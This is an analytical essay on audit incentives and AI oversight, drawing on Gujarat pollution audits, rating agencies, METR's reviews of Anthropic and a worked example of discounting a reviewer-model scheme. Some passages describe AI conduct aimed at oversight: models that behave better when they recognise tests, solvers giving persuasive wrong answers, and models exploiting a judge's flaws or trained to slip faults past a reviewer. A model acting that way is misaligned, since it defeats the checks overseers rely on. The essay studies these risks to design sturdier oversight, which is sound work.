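Under the old system, auditors whom the factories had chosen reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The repeated readings showed that 59% did. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many had picked a number that would pass.

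Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the treated factories, where a different party chose and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Emissions from the treated factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, about a fifth of the usual spread between factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which makes sense because Gujarat's regulator could already close a factory or cut off its electricity, and tended to keep those penalties for extreme cases. Honest reports gave the regulator the information it needed to use these powers.

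Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the re-checks. They also helped run the scheme, and an ordinary office might have run it less carefully. But the experiment compared randomly chosen groups and measured the outcome the mechanism exists to improve, and few studies in this field do both. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as its normal rule.

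Sending more inspectors isn't an adequate substitute. In another experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, the same four economists roughly doubled government inspections at a random set of factories. Average emissions hardly changed. Inspectors already used their own judgement to visit the likely worst offenders, and most of the extra visits went to factories whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty.

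### Credit ratings and reputation

Rating agencies judge how likely a bond is to be repaid. Investors paid for these ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis.

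John Griffin and Dragon Tang found in 2012 that a leading rating agency had often given its top rating to a larger share of a complex security than its own model supported. The securities with the biggest upward adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Even an honest agency would have had to downgrade many securities, because few people foresaw such a large fall in house prices.

The main argument in the agencies' defence is that they have a reputation to protect. A rating is worth paying for only if investors believe it, so an agency that inflates one client's rating risks its income from all the others. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) found evidence for this in corporate bonds, where the agencies didn't seem to delay downgrades to please the issuers.

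Two other studies suggest that reputation isn't enough. Moody's began to charge issuers a few years before its rival Standard & Poor's did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds in those years, and that the difference disappeared once both charged issuers. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that ratings from these two agencies became more generous and less informative as competition from a third agency, Fitch, increased. Their finding is a reason to doubt that competition between auditors would improve audits.

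Reputation seems to work best as a check on a rating agency when the agency has many small clients and its mistakes come to light quickly. In mortgage securities, a few banks brought much of the business, and errors stayed hidden until house prices fell. An auditor of leading AI developers would be in a similar position, with perhaps half a dozen possible clients and mistakes that may not show for years.

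### Why an honest auditor stops looking

An auditor can also fail without lying, by not checking carefully. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this with two AI systems. A solver produces answers and can gain by giving a persuasive wrong one. An auditor decides whether to check each answer, and checking uses resources.

If the auditor earns 10 for catching a wrong answer and pays 1 for each check, its average gain from a check depends on how often the solver misbehaves.

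| Share of answers that are wrong | Average reward per check | Gain after the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | +4.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1% | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The less often the solver misbehaves, the less the auditor gains by checking. If the rate of misbehavior falls below 10%, the auditor does better to stop checking, and the solver can then return to giving wrong answers. In the only equilibrium, the solver misbehaves 10% of the time and the auditor checks just often enough to make the solver indifferent between behaving and misbehaving. If a wrong answer gains the solver 2 and the penalty for getting caught is 8, the auditor checks a quarter of the answers.

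If the solver's penalty doubles to 16, in equilibrium the auditor checks an eighth of the answers instead of a quarter, and the solver still misbehaves 10% of the time. The auditor's payoffs determine the rate of misbehaviour. To reduce it to 1%, the designer has to raise the reward for a catch from 10 to 100 or cut the cost of checking by 90%. On this model, a legislature that raised fines on AI developers without changing auditors' pay might get fewer inspections and no better conduct.

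Agarwal and colleagues note that behaviour needn't settle at this equilibrium, so they let a program adjust both systems' rewards during training. With this method, a small coding model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced 52% fewer hallucinations (confident wrong answers) than with the best alternative they tried. On another programming benchmark, it produced 32% fewer than with a simple fixed reward. This is promising for training, but a regulator would find the method harder to use, because code is easy to test for correctness, while a regulator may never learn which companies misbehaved. Companies would also object to penalties that changed every month.

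Human overseers have the same problem. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable. Suppose careful review of one answer takes effort that an employee values at $10, and her employer discovers that she skipped it only when an error gets through. She will do the work only if the pay she could lose, multiplied by the chance of an error, is at least $10. She must therefore have $100 at stake on each answer if one in ten contains an error, and $10,000 if one in a thousand does.

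Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company may rationally prefer a less reliable AI system, or none, or may use the AI without review and accept occasional failures. They recommend systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. Another remedy is to add known errors, as airports do when they show security staff fake images of weapons. If an operator plants faults in a fifth of the material and the auditor can't recognise which ones are planted, the auditor in the table gains 1 on average from each check. It then has a reason to keep checking even when the solver never misbehaves.

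### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside reviews of an AI developer come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has since examined Anthropic's risk reports several times. Because METR doesn't compete for fees, its reviews are better evidence of what outside reviewers can achieve with access than of what a market for audits would achieve.

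In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that called the risk from automated research very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, whose summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

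Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low. It also revealed an ordinary administrative failure. Filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons hadn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

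Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

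Anyone who had read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. This was still a light review based on Anthropic's own document, so METR assessed the company's argument without inspecting the systems behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, which is to its credit. But if a company can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set, and readers can't tell how many it has blocked.

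Anthropic changed these terms that month. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It says evaluators should see that material and report their evidence and conclusions, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

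METR had much fuller access for its next reviews, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

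Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, had warned about this situation in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators and companies can't get away with hiring friendly ones. She also thinks talk of verification is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. An auditor can check a factory's smoke against a legal limit, but AI developers have no agreed limit for the risk of losing control of a model.

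Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

The charge about social ties describes METR fairly, but METR's published criticism counts against it being simply lenient. The point about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that takes no fee still needs access, and fear of losing access can have the same effect as fear of losing a client. Bank supervisors, whom Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave as a precedent, don't need the bank's permission to stay.

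### Which of Gujarat's repairs would carry over

Central payment would be the easiest to copy. A government could charge every large developer a levy and pay the auditors from it. A law would have to make audits compulsory, because a company that disliked the arrangement could otherwise decline the audit. SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to undergo one.

Random assignment needs a pool of capable auditors, and few organisations can now assess a leading model. Assigning a new auditor every year would also waste the months each one spends learning how a company's systems fit together. Three-year terms would keep most of the benefit of random assignment, provided the company has no say in choosing the next auditor. The pool would still be small, however, and if two members of a four-member pool share funders, staff or an office with the developers, a random draw will often choose one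 with a conflict.

The re-checks are the hardest to transfer and probably the most important. In Gujarat an engineer could put a second probe into the same chimney. Nobody can directly measure whether catastrophic risk is low, so an audit of an AI developer relies mostly on proxies drawn from tests, records and interviews. A second team could still repeat parts of the audit, for example by rerunning a sample of tests or drawing a fresh sample of monitoring logs. It could also check whether a filter was running, and doing so for contractors' conversations might have exposed Anthropic's gap months earlier. Pay for accuracy should cover only these repeatable parts, because paying auditors to match each other's overall opinions would bring back the weaknesses of peer scoring.

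Even competent AI auditors may face a source of error that Gujarat's auditors didn't. A chimney emits the same smoke whoever is watching, at least if the inspector arrives unannounced, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations. If a model does this, a second team running the same test would get the same misleading result.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could act on a bad report. SB 813 attaches no penalty to a poor assessment, and the developer may keep it private. Under a market scheme with real consequences, audit errors would probably be corrected unequally too. A developer that thinks an auditor has been too harsh can dispute the findings, appeal or hire another firm, but the people a lenient audit puts at risk may never learn of it. Letting outsiders request a re-check would help, as would re-checking some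 audits at random, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

The agency running the market would need oversight too. California's agency must consult working groups that include engineers from AI companies when it writes the criteria, and it can revise the criteria later. It needs the engineers' knowledge, but their companies have an interest in easy standards. The law lets designated auditors redact trade secrets from the annual reports they file, though they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Those reports cover the auditors' methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to include the auditors' findings.

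## How large the discount should be

An evaluator who discounts a proposal by 40% could mean any of three things. She may think there is a 60% chance that every premise of the proof will hold, so that the guarantee applies. She may expect the mechanism to deliver 60% of its promised benefit. Or she may mean only that she now ranks the proposal below another.

A mechanism can lose its guarantee and still keep most of its value. In the laboratory second-price auctions, so many people overbid that the premise of honest bidding was plainly false, and the guarantee didn't apply. But in the earlier numerical example, an overbid of 10 changed the result in only one auction in ten.

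Suppose an oversight mechanism would catch 80 of every 100 serious faults in an AI system's work if all its premises held, and 30 if any of them failed. If *P* is the chance that they all hold, the expected number caught is 80*P* + 30(1 − *P*). With *P* at 53%, that is about 57, so the benefit falls by 29% even though there is a 47% chance that at least one premise fails. If staff who check the work themselves would catch 50, the mechanism is still better, as it is for any *P* above 40%. But if the mechanism catches nothing when a premise fails, the expected number drops to just over 42 and the staff do better. The mechanism could even do harm if staff stop checking because they trust it.

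A discount affects the ranking of the options only if it is a larger percentage for some than for others.

### Multiplying premises together

The simplest way to estimate *P* is to give each premise a probability and multiply. If six premises are independent and each is 90% likely, the probability that they all hold is 53%. This figure changes a good deal if the premises aren't independent.

| How the premises are related | Chance that all six hold |
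|---|---|
| No two ever fail together | 40% |
| Independent | 53% |
| All depend on whether the operator is careful | 72% |
| All stand or fall together | 90% |

The 72% comes from assuming that four in five developers are careful and satisfy each premise 98% of the time, while the rest are careless and satisfy each one 58% of the time. An evaluator who can't tell whether a developer is careful should still give each premise a 90% probability. The chance that all six hold becomes 89% if she learns that the developer is careful and 4% if she learns that it is careless. She may therefore learn more from the developer's record of following other rules than from carefully estimating the six premises separately.

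The best-known argument from multiplication concerns an American jobs programme. In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky studied a federal plan to pay for an aircraft hangar and terminal in Oakland, California. A private company would lease the terminal, expand, and hire minority workers. According to *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), the money was available and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky put this down to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many people had to approve many things and then keep to what they had agreed.

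If a project needs 70 approvals and each is 95% likely, the chance of getting all of them is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%. Even at 99% each, the chance is only 49%. By this reasoning, government programmes would rarely work.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials have better options than asking 70 people once each. If they can ask again after a refusal, with the same odds, each approval becomes 99.75% likely and the chance of getting all 70 rises to 84%. If they bundle the 70 decisions into 10 packages, each still 95% likely to be approved, they succeed 60% of the time. Early approvals may also make later ones easier to get, and officials can drop the parts of a plan that need the most consent. The 84% is probably too high, because someone who has refused once is more likely than average to refuse again, but 3% is still a poor forecast for a project with persistent managers.

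*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) makes the more basic criticism that the probabilities in the original argument had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special kind of programme. The 90% in the table above has no empirical basis either. Multiplying probabilities is a useful reminder that a long list of likely premises can be unlikely as a whole, but it can't tell us how large the discount should be when the probabilities are guesses.

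Bowen's reply also applies only partly to AI oversight. Retrying helps with failures that somebody notices, such as a missing hangar, but not with a judge's undetected mistakes.

### The same contract under a charity and a government

Measured gaps between a trial and routine administration are a better guide, and *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi et al., 2018) reports an unusually direct measurement. Kenya planned to hire primary-school teachers on fixed-term contracts at far below civil-service pay. Contract teachers have a reason to work harder because they might lose their jobs, and earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that they raised test scores. The researchers randomly assigned 192 government schools to three equal groups. One group got a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity,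 another got one through the government on the same terms, and the third got no contract teacher.

After 17 months they compared the pupils' scores in English and mathematics with those in the schools that had no extra teacher. The table gives the gains in standard deviations.

| Method | Gain under the charity | Gain under the government | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for scores before the trial | 0.184 | 0.021 | 89% |
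| Unadjusted | 0.153 | 0.124 | 19% |

The two rows differ because the government's schools happened to start with higher scores. Bold and colleagues looked for tampering and for faults in the tests, found nothing that worried them, and prefer the adjusted figures. That seems right. But an evaluator estimating how much a mechanism loses when a government takes it over could get 89% or 19% from this one well-run experiment, depending on whether they use the adjusted figures.

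Differences in the teachers' recorded qualifications explained little of the gap. Pay arrived about three months late under the government and two months late under the charity, and the government's schools were less likely to get a monitoring visit (85% versus 96%). The larger cause seems to have been political. In October 2010, while the trial was still running, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike, and the government gave permanent jobs to all 18,000.

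That deal didn't cover the teachers in the trial. Even so, 38% of the government's teachers said the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's. Someone who expects a permanent job has less to fear from a temporary contract, just as Taiwan's landowners had little to fear from a forced sale they didn't expect. Where the government's teachers had no contact with the union or with teachers from the national programme, the gap in scores was about half as large. This evidence is suggestive, because contact with the union wasn't randomly assigned. If it is right, a small pilot run by the same ministry a year earlier would have missed half the problem, since a small pilot gives a union little to strike about.

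Bold and colleagues also varied pay, hiring and whether each school's management committee got training in supervising the teacher. The government's schools with higher pay, central hiring and a trained committee gained 0.53 standard deviations, but there were only four of them. The national programme left out the training. Of the versions the government ran in the trial, the one most like the national programme had the worst result. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the operator intends to run the version that worked.

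### Nudges in journals and in government offices

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a better reminder letter, that leaves the options unchanged. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 randomised trials on 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American "nudge units", which test such changes for governments. On average, these nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points.

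DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference between nudges' effects in published trials and in routine administration to selective publication, which small trials made worse. Routine administration therefore doesn't explain the whole 84% drop. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 2 points, and many teams test it in trials so small that the standard error is 4 points. If journals publish only significant improvements, the published effects will average about 9.6 points. If the trials were large enough to reduce the standard error to half a point, the published effects would average 2.03 points.

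Of the 7.3 points between the two averages, about 5.1 probably never reflected a real effect, and so were not lost in administration. Differences between the nudges account for most of the other 2.2 points. Some of these differences may count as administration, because DellaVigna and Linos (2020) note in the working-paper version that the trials differed in whether people got a letter or a personal conversation, and they think institutional constraints are a likely reason.

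A team researching AI oversight may try several protocols and write up only the one that worked, which can make its benefit look larger than it is. An evaluator should correct the reported result for this selection before applying the administrative discount. Otherwise, she will blame the operator for losing a benefit that the mechanism never had.

The working paper also compared the results with forecasts. Most forecasters expected too much from the government trials, but nudge practitioners were almost exactly right. People who have run something similar may therefore be the best at estimating a discount, but no one has yet run AI debate as a routine safeguard for long enough to have that experience.

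### Which cases to compare with

Reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, makes this use of experience systematic. People planning a project tend to think about its details and underestimate its cost and duration. With this method, they start from the record of similar projects. If a city's last 20 software projects took a median of 40% longer than planned, the forecaster adds 40% to the new schedule and then adjusts for any real differences between the new project and the earlier ones.

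It is hard to decide which past schemes count as "similar". A flight belongs to several classes at once, such as all aircraft, that model and that airline's fleet, and its estimated crash risk depends on which class is used, though all the estimates are small. For an AI debate scheme, the class could be auctions, audits, government programmes or methods of training AI models. Even among renewable energy auctions, the share of winning projects that developers built ranged from under a quarter to all of them. An analyst could therefore justify almost any discount by choosing a convenient class. These records also measure different things, and a debate between AI systems has no obvious equivalent of a completed wind farm.

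A narrow class, such as automated code reviewers scored on planted faults, would be more useful than all of these. Developers could create one fairly quickly by publishing such results, including the bad ones, in a common format. Until they do, any starting figure is a judgement, and the evaluator should say where it came from.

### A worked discount

The proposal and all the numbers in this example are invented. A developer uses an AI model to write changes to its software. The developer proposes that a second AI system review every change and earn a reward for each reported fault that a judge model confirms. Software then blocks the change until someone repairs it. A proof shows that the reviewer does best by reporting every serious fault it finds. In a demonstration, the scheme blocked 80 of 100 planted faults. The developer's staff now review the changes by hand, and in ordinary work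 they catch 40 of every 100 faults.

The evaluator starts with the 80, then learns that the developer tried ten versions of the instructions and reported only the best result. She asks for another run of the best version on new faults. It blocks 70, which she takes as her starting estimate.

She then asks about each weak point and writes down the lowest and highest share of the remaining catches she thinks would survive it.

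| Weak point | What she learns | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy measurement | The judge confirmed 9 in 10 real faults, but in a different programming language | 80% | 95% |
| Unenforced consequences | A manager can lift a block, and nobody counts how often | 75% | 95% |
| Unequal access to correction | Large customers can have a missed fault investigated, but other users can't | 95% | 100% |
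| Thin or colluding participation | The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it | 70% | 95% |
| Operator departure | The team under review can change the judge's settings | 85% | 100% |
| Participant error | The reviewer held back a few doubtful reports that the proof says it should make | 95% | 100% |

Multiplying the shares is reasonable because a fault is caught only if the reviewer reports it, the judge confirms it, and the manager leaves the block in place. The highest shares multiply to 86%, which gives 60 faults caught in every 100. The lowest multiply to 32%, which gives 23. The midpoints give 38, a discount of 46% from the starting estimate and 53% from the figure in the demonstration.

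If the weak points were unrelated, all six shares would be very unlikely to be low at once. But a single careless team could cause several of the weak points, so the evaluator shouldn't narrow the range much. The range runs from well below the 40 faults that staff catch now to well above, so she can't yet rank the two methods. Unequal access to correction hardly changes the total, but it affects who suffers from the faults that get through, which she may care about separately.

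The developer can settle much of this with little work. Over two weeks, staff plant 150 faults in real changes, let the reviewer, the judge and the managers handle them as usual, and remove any that remain before release. At an hour per fault, this takes 150 hours. Staff should also record whether the reviewer can tell sound code from faulty code better than the judge can, since debate didn't help in the pairings where the critic had no such advantage. A separate team should recheck some of the results, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings.

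Suppose the scheme blocks 90 of the 150, or 60%. Sampling error alone puts the true rate roughly between 52% and 68%. This measurement replaces the starting estimate and most of the table, because it already includes the judge's mistakes, the shared blind spots and the managers' habits in a normal fortnight. It doesn't cover what happens when a launch is late and managers are under pressure, or real faults unlike the ones staff planted. If the evaluator thinks the scheme would still make 75% to 100% of its catches in those cases, her new range is 39% to 68%. Almost all of that range is above 40%, so she can recommend the scheme.

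If it instead blocks 45 of the 150, the range is 23 to 37 before any further discount, and she should reject it. Either result would be far more useful than another week of work on the table.

### The argument for discounting and its objections

The general case for a discount has five steps.

1. A guarantee protects people only if its premises hold.
2. Somebody has to make some of those premises true, by measuring, judging, enforcing or following the rule.
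3. Organisations often do this work badly, even when they have done it for decades.
4. AI oversight needs work of the same kind, and nobody has a long record of doing it.
5. An evaluator should therefore trust an untried mechanism less than its proof alone would suggest, by an amount that depends on the evidence about its administration.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The claim that organisations often do the work badly has strong support in property taxation and less consistent support in auctions. The quality of their work also varies widely, so an average discount would have been too small for Cook County's assessor's office before its reform and too large afterwards.

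One objection is that the alternatives have administrative gaps too. A developer that turns down a formal mechanism will rely on something else, probably the judgement of managers who want to release the product. Those managers also get tired, give in to pressure and miss things, which is easy to forget because nobody has proved a guarantee about them that would need discounting. Europe's beauty contests for mobile licences had no theorem behind them and mostly did worse than the auctions. In the worked example, the comparison was fair because the 40 came from measuring what staff caught. If the evaluator had used the 70 that the staff's manual led her to expect, the reviewer would have lost the comparison unfairly. This objection seems correct. A discount is a reason to rely less on a mechanism, but it is a reason to reject the mechanism only if an alternative does better after its own discount.

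A related objection is that discounting can penalize designers for being explicit. A designer who lists 12 premises, each 95% likely, gets a joint probability of 54%. A rival who lists three gets 86%, perhaps because he hasn't noticed the other nine. Yet the longer list helps the evaluator by showing her where to look. She can partly correct for this problem by asking both designers about the same six weak points, and she should treat a missing answer as uncertainty rather than as good news.

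The inference from tax offices to AI is the easiest to dispute. Software applies a rule more consistently than an office does, and it is far easier to test. Cook County's assessor waits three years to try a new method on the same homes, but a developer can run thousands of debates overnight. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on cases of that kind is below 0.1%. No tax office has had evidence like that. Where a developer has it, the discount for those cases should be very small.

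Software doesn't remove administration, though. People still decide where to run it, and Anthropic's filters missed its contractors' conversations for months. A faulty program also makes the same mistake every time, whereas clerks tend to err in different directions.

The more serious reply is that an AI participant may search much harder for errors than a taxpayer does. Homeowners in the poorest parts of Cook County seldom appealed, even though filing was free, whereas a model in training can make tens of thousands of attempts. If a judge has a flaw that appears in one case in 10,000, a test on 3,000 random cases has a 74% chance of missing it. A model that tries 50,000 variations has a better than 99% chance of hitting it at least once. If training then reinforces what worked, a flaw that the test would probably miss could become routine in use.

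A pilot's average result is therefore too high if the participants will keep learning afterwards. The developer in the example could train a copy of its code-writing model to get faulty changes past the reviewer, then repeat the pilot with that copy. If the share of faults that the scheme blocks falls from 60% to 35%, the lower figure is the better guide to how well the scheme would work over time. That figure is also below the 40% that staff catch now, but staff were checking a model that hadn't been trained to get faults past them. For a fair comparison, they would have to review the trained copy's changes too.
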